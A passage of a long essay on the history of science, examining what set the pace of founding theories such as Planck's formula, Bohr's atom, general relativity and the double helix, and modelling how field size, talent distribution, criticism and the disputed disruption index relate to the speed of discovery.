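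More theorists could hardly have found the formula sooner. Before 1899 they had no reason to want a new one, and Planck had just supplied a theoretical basis for the old one, which was wrong. Instruments explain when the formula was found, but they explain much less about the quantum itself. Planck wanted a rigorous basis for the second law of thermodynamics. Many textbooks say he introduced quanta to escape the "ultraviolet catastrophe", the absurd amount of radiation that classical physics predicts at high frequencies, but Kragh calls this a myth. Planck did not accept the classical argument, and physicists began to discuss the catastrophe only years later. They had the right formula within weeks of the measurements, but for most of a decade they paid little attention to what it meant, and more theorists could have shortened that delay.

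### Balmer's formula and Bohr's atom

Spectral lines look at first like a much longer lag. On 25 June 1884 the mathematician Johann Balmer told a scientific society in Basel that he had found a rule for hydrogen's four visible lines, which he published in 1885:

λ = 3645.6 × m² / (m² − 4)

Here λ is the wavelength in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) and m is 3, 4, 5 or 6. For m = 3 the rule gives 6,562, the red line. Redžić (2024), in *A path to Balmer's formula*, calls the lecture the crucial point in the development of quantum physics, and notes that Balmer never revealed how he had found the rule. Turned upside down, it becomes

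1/λ = (4/3645.6) × (1/4 − 1/m²)

Frequency is proportional to 1/λ, so each spectral line's frequency is a difference between two terms. Bohr's 1913 equation has the same form, with energies as the terms.

Nobody could have explained Balmer's rule for the hydrogen spectrum when he published it in 1885, because J. J. Thomson did not identify the electron until 1897, Planck's constant dates from 1900 and Rutherford's nucleus from 1911. Even in 1912, according to *Early Atomic Models* (2012), physicists were not certain that hydrogen has only one electron. Bohr supplied some of the best evidence for this in January 1913, from the way hydrogen slows alpha particles. His explanation of the rule that year came twenty-eight years after Balmer published it, but only two years after Rutherford proposed the nucleus.

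Bohr did not start from Balmer's rule either. Heilbron, in *Bohr's first theories of the atom*, describes Bohr's method as finding where a theory fails and exploiting the failure. Bohr began with the problem that Rutherford's atom should collapse, a conflict between theories rather than an unexplained measurement. His letters of January and February 1913 leave spectra out. Heilbron points to interventions by two other physicists, J. W. Nicholson and H. M. Hansen, before Bohr took up hydrogen's spectrum. By March, Bohr had derived Balmer's rule.

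Theorists might have gained a little time before 1911. In 1910 Arthur Haas applied Planck's constant to an older model of the atom, a ball of positive charge with an electron circling on its surface. The pull on an electron there is the same as it would be from a nucleus, so solving his equation for the atom's radius gives the one Bohr derived three years later. But Haas assumed that the atom's light has the same frequency as the electron's motion, and so did Nicholson in 1912. Bohr dropped that assumption. If a few more people had tried applying Planck's constant to atoms, one of them might have dropped it a year or two sooner.

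Bohr's theory also let him reinterpret old data. Astronomers had seen a series of lines in starlight that most people attributed to hydrogen. Bohr assigned them to helium that had lost one electron, and *The Spectrum of He+ as a Proving Ground for Bohr's Model* (2024) reports that his theory matched them to five digits. The match persuaded many doubters.

### Helium, the Zeeman effect and dispersion

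Ordinary helium, with two electrons, caused more trouble. *Blurred orbits and blurred particles* (Gimeno and Xipell, 2025) reviews the attempts to model it. Bohr put both electrons on one circle, opposite each other, and his model predicted that removing one would take 28.8 electronvolts. The accepted measurement was 25.4, plus or minus 0.25. By 1922 the most promising model had two circular orbits at an angle to each other, but John Van Vleck calculated that it gave 20.7. In 1923 Born and Heisenberg tried a more general family of orbits, which also failed, and concluded that either the quantum rules or the laws of motion must be wrong. That year Born wrote that physicists must rebuild all their concepts from the ground up, as Ball recounts in *The Tumultuous Birth of Quantum Mechanics*.

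The anomalous Zeeman effect was the other notorious failure. Classical theory could explain why a magnetic field splits some spectral lines into three, but sodium's two yellow lines split into four and six. Physicists had known of such patterns since the late 1890s but lacked the idea that each electron has its own spin, which George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit proposed in 1925.

These failures are the best evidence for the view that anomalies drive theory. Kuhn made the case in a lecture on the "crisis" of 1922 to 1925, which he gave at least four times from 1965 but never published. In *Sharpening Philosophical Concepts*, Potters reconstructs the lecture from Kuhn's papers. Kuhn counted the people who published each year on helium, the anomalous Zeeman effect and dispersion. Work on helium peaked in 1922–23, fell away while physicists turned to the other two problems, and recovered after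 matrix mechanics appeared. He concluded that the helium problem had destroyed physicists' confidence without showing them what to do next. Dispersion gave them a way forward because classical physics had a detailed theory of it that they could translate into quantum terms.

The counts do not prove there was a crisis, because they would look much the same if physicists had simply moved to more tractable problems. Seth points out in *Memories of Crisis* that some quantum theorists found the failure of Bohr's models neither surprising nor demoralizing. Kuhn thought wave mechanics came from a different, older worry, Einstein's unease about the foundations. That unease became productive only once it was tied to a concrete problem, the Compton effect, in which X-rays bounce off electrons as particles would.

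Duncan and Janssen's *On the verge of Umdeutung in Minnesota* gives another reason to think helium mattered. Van Vleck learned advanced classical mechanics by struggling with the helium problem, which let him correct other people's errors about dispersion. In October 1924 he published a paper that, in hindsight, comes close to matrix mechanics. He then spent months writing a survey of the old quantum theory, and the survey was nearly obsolete when it came out. Kramers, Born and Jordan were also close. With four people this close, another dozen theorists in 1924 would probably have saved only months. Extra theorists might have made more difference earlier, since the classical theory of dispersion was decades old and the quantum version needed no new experiment.

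Helium became important again as a test of quantum mechanics. Heisenberg returned to it in 1926 and explained why it has two sets of spectral lines. *Majorana solutions to the two-electron problem* (2012) credits later calculations of helium's lowest energy with helping physicists accept the new theory.

### Mercury before and after general relativity

Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 arcseconds of this movement per century, but in 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that the perihelion moves faster than that. Later work put the excess at about 43 arcseconds per century. Le Verrier suspected an unseen planet, because similar reasoning had led him to Neptune in 1846. Others tried small changes to Newton's law of gravity. In the next forty-eight years, nobody got from the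 anomaly to anything like general relativity. This is not surprising, because many theories can fit a single number.

Einstein hoped from 1907 onwards to explain the anomaly in Mercury's perihelion motion, yet it did not guide his work. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) publishes the calculations he and Besso made in June 1913 from the *Entwurf* equations. Their first answer was 1,821 seconds of arc, and Einstein wrote beside it that he had checked it independently. They had used a solar mass ten times too large, and because the formula squares the mass, the answer was a hundred times too large. With the correct mass, the equations gave 18 seconds, less than half of what they needed.

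*Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) discusses why Einstein did not reject the *Entwurf* equations. He told almost nobody about the discrepancy and kept working on the theory. Janssen and Renn think this was rational, because the theory did not contradict the observations and something else might account for the other 25 seconds. Einstein and Besso checked whether the Sun's rotation could, but its effect was tiny and in the wrong direction. He did cite the 18 seconds against the theory in November 1915, but he had already abandoned it by then.

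The final theory adds this angle, in radians, to each orbit:

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

G and c are the same constants as in the field equations, M is the Sun's mass, a is half the long axis of Mercury's orbit, and e measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury, the formula gives 0.1035 seconds of arc per orbit. Mercury makes about 415 orbits in a century, so the predicted total is 43 seconds, compared with a measured discrepancy of 45 ± 5 seconds. The *Entwurf* equations give exactly five twelfths of the predicted 43 seconds.

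The match gave Einstein heart palpitations, by his own account, and it must have strengthened his trust in the new equations. But he had known about the anomaly throughout his search, and it had neither led him to the right theory nor made him give up the wrong one. In 1952 he wrote to Born that the equations would be convincing even if all three classic tests had failed. This was easier to say after the tests had succeeded, but it fits the way he treated Mercury in 1913.

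### The eclipses of 1914 and 1919

The 1919 eclipse measurement came too late to help anyone find general relativity. On 29 May, British astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun from Sobral, in Brazil, and from the island of Príncipe, off West Africa. General relativity predicts that light grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 seconds of arc, and a Newtonian calculation gives half that. The best Sobral plates gave 1.98 and the Príncipe plates 1.61. A second telescope at Sobral gave a figure close to the Newtonian one, which the astronomers set aside because the images were out of focus.

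Sharp photographs of the August 1914 eclipse could have saved Einstein up to a year, if he had believed them. The *Entwurf* theory also predicted the smaller bending, so if Freundlich had got such photographs in Crimea, they would have shown that it was wrong by a factor of two. Einstein explained away the theory's total for Mercury, which was too small, but a bending twice as large as predicted would have been harder to explain away.

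### Chargaff, Franklin and the double helix

The double helix depended more closely on new data than any other discovery in early molecular biology. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had found that DNA contains about as much adenine as thymine (about 30 per cent each in human DNA) and about as much guanine as cytosine (about 20 per cent each). He had no structure to explain the ratios. In May 1952 Rosalind Franklin and her student Raymond Gosling took an unusually clear X-ray photograph of DNA. Watson saw it at the end of January 1953, and he and Crick had their model by early March.

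The photograph shows an X-shaped pattern, which indicates a helix. The spacing of its spots implies that the bases are 3.4 ångströms apart and that the helix repeats every 34 ångströms, so each turn has ten bases. A report on Franklin's work also gave the crystal's symmetry, from which Crick concluded that the two chains run in opposite directions.

Skilled theorists without these data went wrong. Watson and Crick built a three-chain model in 1951, and Linus Pauling, probably the best model builder alive, published another three-chain model early in 1953, based on poorer photographs. Both models put the phosphate groups in the middle, where their negative charges would push the chains apart. More model builders in 1951 would probably have produced more bad models. But Franklin's notes show that she had settled on two chains by February 1953, so someone would probably have found the structure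 soon even without Watson and Crick.

Chargaff's ratios played a smaller part than their fame suggests. Watson and Crick knew of them in 1952, but by Watson's account he found the base pairs by shuffling cardboard cutouts, after a colleague told him that textbooks drew the bases wrongly. The pairs immediately explained the ratios. Like Balmer's rule, the ratios did more to confirm a model than to suggest one.

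### When the facts were already there

Neither anomalies nor instruments explain the timing of population genetics, information theory or the fluctuation test. Biologists had more data on inheritance than they used, Shannon had no anomaly to explain, and Luria and Delbrück worked with standard plates and bacteria. For general relativity, the key fact about falling bodies had been known for centuries and the geometry already existed. The theory still needed Einstein's interpretation of that fact and then a way to connect it to the geometry.

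These cases support the view that theorizing sets the pace. Ball thinks scientists are more likely to overlook a radical idea than to resist it, which fits the cases better than Kuhn's picture of a profession clinging to a failing theory. The cases also show a weakness in the whole exercise, because a wait of this kind looks in hindsight like a shortage of theorists, when in fact there were plenty who never asked the question.

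### Steam engines before thermodynamics

The steam engine is the usual example for incremental work. In *What do paradigm shifts look like?*, a discussion of how to choose research directions in alignment, a machine learning doctoral student and self-described amateur in economic history takes it up. Thomas Newcomen built a practical engine in 1712, but it wasted most of its heat by cooling and reheating the same cylinder on every stroke. In the 1760s James Watt moved the cooling to a separate condenser, and high-pressure engines followed. It was not until 1824, more than a century after Newcomen's engine, that the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work any engine could get from a given amount of heat.

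Carnot imagined an ideal engine that can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from cold to hot. If some other engine got more work from the same heat, it could drive the ideal engine in reverse, put all the heat back and have work left over. That would be perpetual motion, so no engine can beat the ideal one. In modern terms the largest share of heat that can become work is

1 − T_cold / T_hot

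with temperatures in kelvin. An engine with a boiler at 100 °C and a condenser at 40 °C can reach at most 16 per cent. Raising the boiler to 180 °C, which requires high pressure, raises the limit to 31 per cent.

Carnot got his question from the engines, and Watt's version, with a hot boiler and a separate cold condenser, made the question easier to frame. This is good evidence that practical work can come first, but it doesn't show that all of the work was necessary. Carnot's argument uses little that an engineer of the 1780s did not know, so perhaps it could have come forty years earlier if someone had asked the question. The same answer gives an opposite example from medicine, where sailors' doctors found cures for scurvy and then lost them because nobody knew why they worked.

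Among the founding theories, Planck's formula looks most like the case of the steam engine, since it grew out of routine work on lamps. Better radios and telephones contributed somewhat to information theory, but incremental improvements in measuring gravity contributed almost nothing to general relativity.

### Which waits more theorists could have shortened

The table sorts the cases by which ingredient came last. When the last ingredient was a measurement or an experimental method, the lag is short and theorists could have gained little. The estimates in the last column are rough.

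| Theory | Last ingredient to arrive | Lag | What more theorists could have gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planck's formula, 1900 | Measurement: long-wave radiation, 1900 | Weeks | Nothing |
| Double helix, 1953 | Measurement: X-ray photographs, 1952 | Under a year | Months at most |
| First word of the genetic code, 1961 | Method: cell extracts that make protein, 1950s | A few years | Almost nothing, though biochemists could have gained a year or two |
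| Bohr's atom, 1913 | Measurement: the nucleus, 1911 | 2 years | A year or two |
| Matrix mechanics, 1925 | Formalism: quantum theory of dispersion, 1924 | 1 year | Months after 1924, perhaps a few years before |
| Carnot's theory, 1824 | Question: the limit on any engine | About 60 years after Watt's condenser | Possibly decades |
| Population genetics, 1918–1932 | Question: how fast selection changes gene frequencies | 18 to 32 years after the rediscovery of Mendel | About ten years |
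| Information theory, 1948 | Question: the limit on any noisy channel | About 12 years after FM radio | Several years, if they had asked it |
| General relativity, 1915 | Question, then formalism: gravity as geometry | 10 years after special relativity | Several years, if they had shared Einstein's aim |

The ingredients also depended on one another, so even the top rows are not fixed. No one built Kirchhoff's cavity for more than thirty years, although it needed no new physics. If a theorist had persuaded an experimenter to measure the black-body spectrum in the 1870s, Planck's formula might have come earlier. It is hard to say how much earlier, because sensitive detectors date only from the 1880s.

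## How adding researchers can shorten the wait

More researchers can search in more directions at once, and a larger field is more likely to include someone with a rare ability the problem requires. Once somebody has a new idea, the others can check it and teach it. But a field can become so crowded that good new ideas get little attention.

### Independent search

Suppose that anyone who takes up a problem needs at least s years to learn the background and work through the unavoidable steps. Finding the answer then takes a further random time that averages m years. If people work independently, the field waits only for the luckiest of them. The mathematics is simplest when the random times are exponential, which means that a searcher's chance of success in the next year stays the same however long the search has already lasted. With N researchers, the average wait for the first success is

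s + m/N

The table uses s = 8 and m = 40. In the last column, the theory needs four such steps, one after another, and everyone starts on the next step as soon as anyone finishes the current one.

| Researchers | Average wait for one step | Average wait for four serial steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 years | 192 years |
| 10 | 12 years | 48 years |
| 100 | 8.4 years | 33.6 years |

The first few added researchers save the most time. On a single step, a second researcher saves twenty years, an eleventh saves about four months, and a hundred-and-first saves a day and a half. However many people work on the problem, one step takes at least eight years and four steps take at least thirty-two. If m is zero, extra people save no time. The alignment researcher Nate Soares has used a toy model close to this for his own field.

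The assumption that researchers work independently is the most likely to fail, because researchers who share teachers and reading lists tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a hundred researchers belong to five schools, and everyone in a school thinks so alike that they would all find the answer at the same time. The field then has five independent searches, and the wait is 16 years instead of 8.4. Bacteriologists before 1943 were probably an extreme case, since nearly all of them treated variation between cultures as a nuisance.

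The chance of success is also seldom constant. Before Rutherford proposed the nucleus, nobody had much chance of finding Bohr's atom, and even a hundred times as many researchers would probably still have failed. When a missing prerequisite arrives, everyone's chances rise together, which is one reason independent discoveries often occur close together. N should also include only people working on the problem, so the growth of physics between 1900 and 1909 hardly raised N for quantum theory.

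Serial steps bring another delay, because results take time to reach the researchers who build on them. Pirani used Petrov's classification of curved space-times three years after Petrov published it. A three-year delay between consecutive steps would add nine years to every figure in the last column.

In other ways the model overestimates the wait. Researchers who cooperate can shorten s for each other, as Born and Jordan did for Heisenberg. A clear statement of the problem can shorten it even more, as Einstein's did for Hilbert.

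### Rare talent

Some problems may need an ability that very few people have. The strength of the field then depends on its best member, and how much better that member is likely to be in a larger field depends on how ability is distributed. Height has a thin tail, so nobody is three times as tall as the average person, while wealth has a heavy tail, so the richest person in a town may have a hundred times the average wealth.

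The table compares a thin-tailed distribution with a heavy-tailed one. The thin-tailed one is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 per cent of the average. In the heavy-tailed one, the number of people above a given level falls to a quarter each time that level doubles.

| People in the field | Expected best, thin tail | Expected best, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.23 times the average | 2.8 times the average |
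| 100 | 1.38 times | 8.9 times |
| 1,000 | 1.49 times | 28 times |
| 10,000 | 1.58 times | 89 times |

Expanding a field from 100 people to 10,000 makes its best researcher about 15 per cent better if the distribution of ability has a thin tail, and ten times better if the tail is heavy. The field can therefore stop recruiting quite early if the tail is thin, but should keep recruiting if it is heavy.

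Scientific output has a fairly heavy tail. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) covers 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They had published 138 papers each on average, and the most prolific had published 1,380, or ten times the average. In a group of that size, the ratio would be about one and a half in the thin-tailed example and about nineteen in the heavy-tailed one. But papers are a poor measure of ability. Successful scientists attract money and students, which lead to more papers, and this would stretch the tail even if ability were spread quite evenly.

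The table's figures also depend on the assumption that each recruit is a random draw. The people best suited to a problem may find it by themselves, in which case later recruits add less. Recruiting from other professions partly avoids this, because it reaches people who would otherwise never have come across the problem. Suppose that one scientist in a thousand has the mathematics, the biology and the interest that population genetics needed. A field of 100 would have about a 10 per cent chance of including such a person, and a field of 3,000 about a 95 per cent chance.

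If the best few matter most, it makes sense to try out many people cheaply, as Delbrück did with his summer course on phages.

### Criticism and teaching

Suppose each competent reader has a 5 per cent chance of noticing a particular mistake. One reader will probably miss it, but twenty have a 64 per cent chance of catching it between them, and sixty have a 95 per cent chance. These figures are probably too high for a mistake that everyone learned from the same textbook. The author must also listen, and Einstein did not when Besso told him about the rotation error.

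A larger field has more readers but also more papers. If every researcher writes two papers a year and reads a hundred carefully, the average paper gets fifty careful readings whether the field has fifty members or fifty thousand. An important paper gets more scrutiny in a larger field only if readers can pick it out from the rest.

Journals can also slow criticism. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. A bug in their plotting software had hidden nearly a million papers from one of their charts. Volunteers fixed the software within a few months. The leading critics submitted a critique in 2023, but it took almost three years to appear, according to VUB, the Brussels university where they work. By then, more than a thousand scientific works had cited the original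 study. More critics would hardly have shortened this delay, because it came after the critique was submitted.

Automated feedback could add the equivalent of many more readers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), which describes a large field experiment with such feedback, warns that the criticism may converge on a narrow set of recommendations if many researchers rely on similar AI models. This would repeat the problem of the five schools, with even fewer distinct perspectives.

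Teaching and translation, such as Dobzhansky's version of Wright's mathematics, are easier to credit with saving time. They mostly shorten consolidation, and they shorten the wait only when a later step depends on people understanding an earlier one.

### Crowded fields

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) is the best-known evidence that a field can be too large. Chu and Evans argue that readers faced with too many papers judge each one by how it relates to work they already know. Authors respond by tying their papers to famous ones, and unfamiliar ideas are less likely to be published or read.

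Their other argument compares a field to a sandpile. If grains fall slowly, each has time to settle, and occasionally one sets off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, small avalanches run into each other and none spreads far. In the same way, competition between many new ideas may stop any of them from spreading through the field.

Chu and Evans tested this on about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014, across the 241 subjects in the Web of Science, a citation database. They measured a field's size by the number of papers it published in a year. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000. The share of citations going to the less-cited half of papers fell from 43.7 per cent to a little over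 20 per cent.

The list of leading papers also becomes more stable as fields grow. Across all subjects, the correlation between one year's ranking of the fifty most-cited papers and the next year's rises from 0.25 in fields publishing 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in those publishing 100,000. Papers that joined the most-cited 0.1 per cent typically took nine years to do so in the small fields of 1980, but less than a year in the largest. Chu and Evans think this means that papers in large fields no longer become famous by passing gradually from reader to reader.

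These are correlations, and fields usually grow as they age. Chu and Evans discuss an alternative explanation in their supplementary material, that a young field may try several approaches until it settles on a fruitful one, which then attracts more people. They find an effect of size beyond that of time. They also find that experienced researchers cite famous papers more when their field grows, which fits the argument about overload. Neither finding rules out the alternative. A stable set of famous papers is also roughly what Kuhn expected of a field with a paradigm, so in a preparadigmatic field it might indicate progress.

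Citations to old papers do not show that a field has stopped advancing, either. Chu and Evans point out that molecular biology's most-cited paper dates from 1976 and has ranked first since 1982. It describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a sample. Biologists have discovered a great deal since then while continuing to use the method.

All of physics published only about 2,000 papers in 1909, so the communities that made the five founding theories would have been at or below the small end of the range of field sizes Chu and Evans studied. Their results are a reason to worry about a field growing from 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year, but they provide very little evidence about one growing from twenty researchers to two hundred.

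### The disruption index

Two of Chu and Evans's results, and most of the research on team size, depend on a disputed measure called the disruption index. For a given paper it is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. A score near 1 suggests that the paper has replaced the work it built on, and a score below zero suggests that it has mainly extended that work. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) gives 0.96 for Watson and Crick's paper on the double helix and −0.005 for the 2001 draft of the human genome.

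The index depends partly on how many references a paper has. Suppose F is 20, B is 5 and R is 75, so D is 0.15. If the same paper had ten more references, three of the 20 later papers might cite one of them, which would move those three from F to B, and R might double to 150. D would then be (17 − 8)/175, or about 0.05, for the same discovery.

Reference lists have grown longer. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) reports that the average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Disruption scores should therefore have fallen even if science had not changed. After adjusting for longer lists in 7.8 million articles, Petersen and colleagues found that disruptiveness rose slightly between 2005 and 2015.

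The critique of Park's 2023 study concerns papers with no recorded references, which get a disruptiveness score of 1 as soon as anyone cites them. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that these papers were a shrinking share of the databases and that the decline almost disappeared when they were excluded. The team checked a hundred of these papers at random and found that 93 did have references, which the database had failed to record. When *Nature* published the critique on 12 August 2026, its revised title made the weaker claim that such errors "can partially drive" the decline.

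In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) answered that the decline persists in their own data under the critics' statistical model. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score fell by 0.082, nearly the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize. They also found that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 children's books by Dr. Seuss, which have no references. Some founding works also cite nothing, and Park and colleagues' examples include one by Fisher on population genetics.

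The Economist left the question open. The reply makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to missing references, but it does less to answer the objection about longer reference lists. A more basic objection is that the index may not measure innovation at all. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) used another study's data to rank countries by the share of their papers with a positive score. Iraq came first with 57.5 per cent and Nigeria second with 56, while China had 26.9. They suggest that high scores may partly reflect the citation habits of small or poorly funded research systems.

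The wait for a theory depends on how many breakthroughs a field produces, so a falling share is a poor guide to it, even if the index works. The table uses Chu and Evans's estimates of the share of papers whose scores are in the top 5 per cent overall. The last column is that share multiplied by the size of the field.

| Papers published in the year | Share that is highly disruptive | Number of highly disruptive papers |
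|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8 per cent | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 per cent | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6 per cent | 600 |

A field that publishes a hundred times as many papers produces more highly disruptive ones, but only about seven times as many.

### Small and large teams

The best size for a team is a separate question from the best size for a field, since a hundred people can work alone or in ten teams of ten. Which arrangement is faster depends on how much of the work a team can share. In the search model, a hundred individuals would wait 8.4 years, while ten teams that each work as one searcher would wait 12. But if team members divide up the background reading and cut their preparation from eight years to four, the teams would wait only 4 + 40/10 = 8 years.

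In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 and found that disruption scores fall as teams grow. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans advised funders to act like venture capitalists and pay for many small, largely unconnected projects. John Walsh, who studies science policy, told The Conversation that the effect appears even among teams of one to ten people. He thinks small teams take more chances because less money and fewer careers are at stake.

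Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, instead attribute large teams' lower scores to their longer reference lists. In about 47 million papers, they found that scores fell as team size grew, as Wu and colleagues had. They then deleted references at random from larger teams' papers until every team size had the same distribution of list lengths, and the trend reversed. When they shuffled the citations to remove any real information about disruption, 85 per cent of the fall in scores with longer lists remained.

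They then built a new index that compares a paper with each of its references in turn and averages the results. The average score rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested how well the index separates 1,469 celebrated papers, including Nobel-winning ones, from all the others. It ranks a celebrated paper above an ordinary one at least 94 per cent of the time. The old index does so 26 to 79 per cent of the time, depending on the prize or list.

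Huang and Xie are probably right that the old result is mostly an artefact, but their evidence that large teams do better is weaker. A very highly cited paper will usually beat each of its references on the new index because it has more citations. Prize-winning papers are highly cited and large teams' papers tend to be, so the index may partly measure popularity. Deleting references can also favour large teams, because they lose the most references and a later paper that cites a deleted one can look as if it ignored the earlier work.

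Petersen and colleagues also found that the effect of team size is tiny, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and that it turns positive for teams of eight or more. Together, these studies give little reason to prefer small or large teams in general. They also compare papers by teams that chose their own size, so they cannot show what would have happened if Einstein had worked with nine colleagues.

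### After a leading scientist's death

Azoulay and colleagues studied what happens when a field loses its most prominent member, without using the disruption index. They looked at 452 scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61. For each recent paper from a scientist's laboratory, they used a medical database to find all articles on closely related topics, and treated these as a small subfield. This gave 3,076 subfields, which they compared with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

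After the death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 8.6 per cent, which made up for the loss within five years. Non-collaborators wrote about 38 per cent more papers that ended up in the most-cited 1 per cent, but no more papers that few people cited.

Most of the additional authors came from other fields. They worked on the subfield's main topics but drew mostly on literature from outside it. Outsiders seem to have stayed away earlier because they did not want to challenge a famous expert. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the leading scientists had kept them out by controlling grants or journals. After a leading scientist died, fewer outsiders entered the subfield if the scientist's collaborators were a close-knit group or controlled funding and publication.

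The comparison is convincing because the two sets of subfields had developed similarly until the death, and about 41 per cent of the deaths were sudden. But it covers only the life sciences, which already had a paradigm, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to fields organised differently. It also does not show how much science as a whole gained, since the newcomers would have written other papers if they had stayed in their previous subfields.

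The result suggests that the effective N in the search model can be well below a field's headcount. People who could have tried a different approach were already working nearby, and many of them entered only when the leader was gone. A young field with one or two dominant figures could therefore recruit many people but gain few independent searches if most recruits join those figures' programmes.

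## Size and speed compared across successes and failures

All five founding theories came from small communities, but some took much longer than others. In the table, a dagger (†) marks a head count or a span between two documented dates, and the other figures are estimates. Consolidation ends at a different kind of event for each theory: the Solvay conference of 1927, the linking of relativity groups around 1960, the repair of Shannon's proofs by the mid-1960s, the complete genetic code in 1966, and the Princeton meeting of 1947.

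| | Quantum mechanics | General relativity | Information theory | Molecular biology | Population genetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | Just under 1,200 physics authors in 1900† | 1,595 physics authors in 1909† | Thousands of engineers | Several professions, no total | Hundreds of geneticists |
| Active authors | Perhaps 20 in 1911, up to 200 by 1927 | About 10 | About 10 | 2 phage workers in 1940, dozens in all specialties by 1953 | 15 to 20 over thirty years |
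| Core contributors | 12 | 2 to 4 | 1 | 15 | 3 |
| Wait | 14 years, 1911–1925† | 8 years, 1907–1915† | 20 years, 1928–1948† | 18 years, 1935–1953† | 30 years, 1902–1932† |
| Incubation | About 1 year (Heisenberg) | 8 years (Einstein)† | 9 years (Shannon)† | Under 2 years (Watson and Crick) | About 6 years (Wright) |
| Consolidation | 2 years | 45 years | 17 years | 13 years | 15 years |
| Last input to arrive | Formalism | Question, then formalism | Question | Measurement | Question |

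None of these theories needed more than about fifteen core contributors or had more than about two hundred active authors when it appeared. The cases otherwise have little in common. Quantum mechanics and general relativity both drew on physicists, but quantum mechanics had perhaps twenty times as many active authors.

### Does size go with speed?

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 when they are opposite to +1 when they are identical. If general relativity counts as having three core contributors, the rank correlation between the number of core contributors and the wait is about −0.3, so larger groups tended to be slightly faster.

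Choosing other start and end dates reverses this result. Quantum mechanics takes 25 years if it starts with Planck in 1900, general relativity takes 10 if it starts with special relativity in 1905, information theory takes 12 if it starts with FM radio in the mid-1930s, and population genetics takes 16 if it ends with Fisher's paper of 1918. Molecular biology stays at 18. The correlation then rises to about +0.7, so smaller groups look faster. Historians have used all of these dates, though 1900 is a poor choice because nobody had yet stated the problem of quanta. Five cases ranked at random would give a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about one time in six.

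The choice of founding result matters as much. Counting the complete genetic code as molecular biology's founding result lengthens the field's wait from 18 years to 31 and roughly doubles its number of core contributors. So the table supports neither the claim that small communities are faster nor the claim that they are slower.

### Missing failures

The main problem is that every case in the table succeeded, and better dates would not solve it. If 1,000 small groups each had a 1 per cent chance of founding a theory, and ten large groups each had a 20 per cent chance, the small groups would produce ten theories on average and the large ones two. A historian who studied only the successes would find that five in six came from small groups, although each large group was twenty times as likely to succeed.

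Small groups could found more theories per person even if each were less likely to succeed than a large group. If a group of ten had a 1% chance of founding a theory and a group of a thousand had a 20% chance, a thousand people divided into groups of ten would found one theory on average, compared with 0.2 for a single large group. Choosing between the two arrangements requires knowing how many groups of each size failed.

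Almost every scientific specialty was small in the early twentieth century, so most founding theories of that period would have come from small communities even if size made no difference.

People also remember cases that have heroes. The LessWrong list that put Shannon first was of discoveries that nobody else was close to making, so it was bound to favour lone discoverers. Counting core contributors adds to the bias, because historians can identify them only by looking back from a finished theory. A failed programme has no core contributors by definition, however many able people worked on it, so comparisons with failures have to count active authors instead.

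### Promise attracts people

Communities often grow because a field already looks promising. Most of the two hundred early papers on quantum mechanics came after Heisenberg's breakthrough, so their number cannot explain that breakthrough.

String theory, a candidate for a quantum theory of gravity, grew in a similar way. *Subjectifying objectivity* (Gilbert and Loveridge, 2020) draws on interviews with 50 researchers on quantum gravity. One was a physicist who had put gravity aside to think about what the next particle accelerator might find. In the autumn of 1984, Edward Witten had just received a paper by Michael Green and John Schwarz that removed an inconsistency from string theory. The physicist decided to take the subject seriously after watching Witten work out the paper's consequences on a blackboard.

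Difficulty can also make a community large, because the longer a famous problem stays open, the more people have time to start working on it. Hard problems may therefore have both large communities and long waits even if every newcomer helps. Comparing the five successes with similar programmes that did not produce an accepted theory can help show what effect size has.

### Unified field theory

General relativity describes gravity but does not explain electromagnetism. From the 1920s Einstein tried to derive both from a single geometry. In one version he dropped the rule that gᵢⱼ equals gⱼᵢ, which gave the metric tensor sixteen independent entries instead of ten. The ten in the symmetric part could describe gravity, and the remaining six could describe the three electric and three magnetic components of the electromagnetic field. Kaluza–Klein theory instead added a fifth dimension.

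Einstein worked on unified theories until his death in 1955. They were the subject of about a quarter of his original research papers and about half of those he wrote after 1920, according to *Reason and Method in Einstein's Relativity* (2018).

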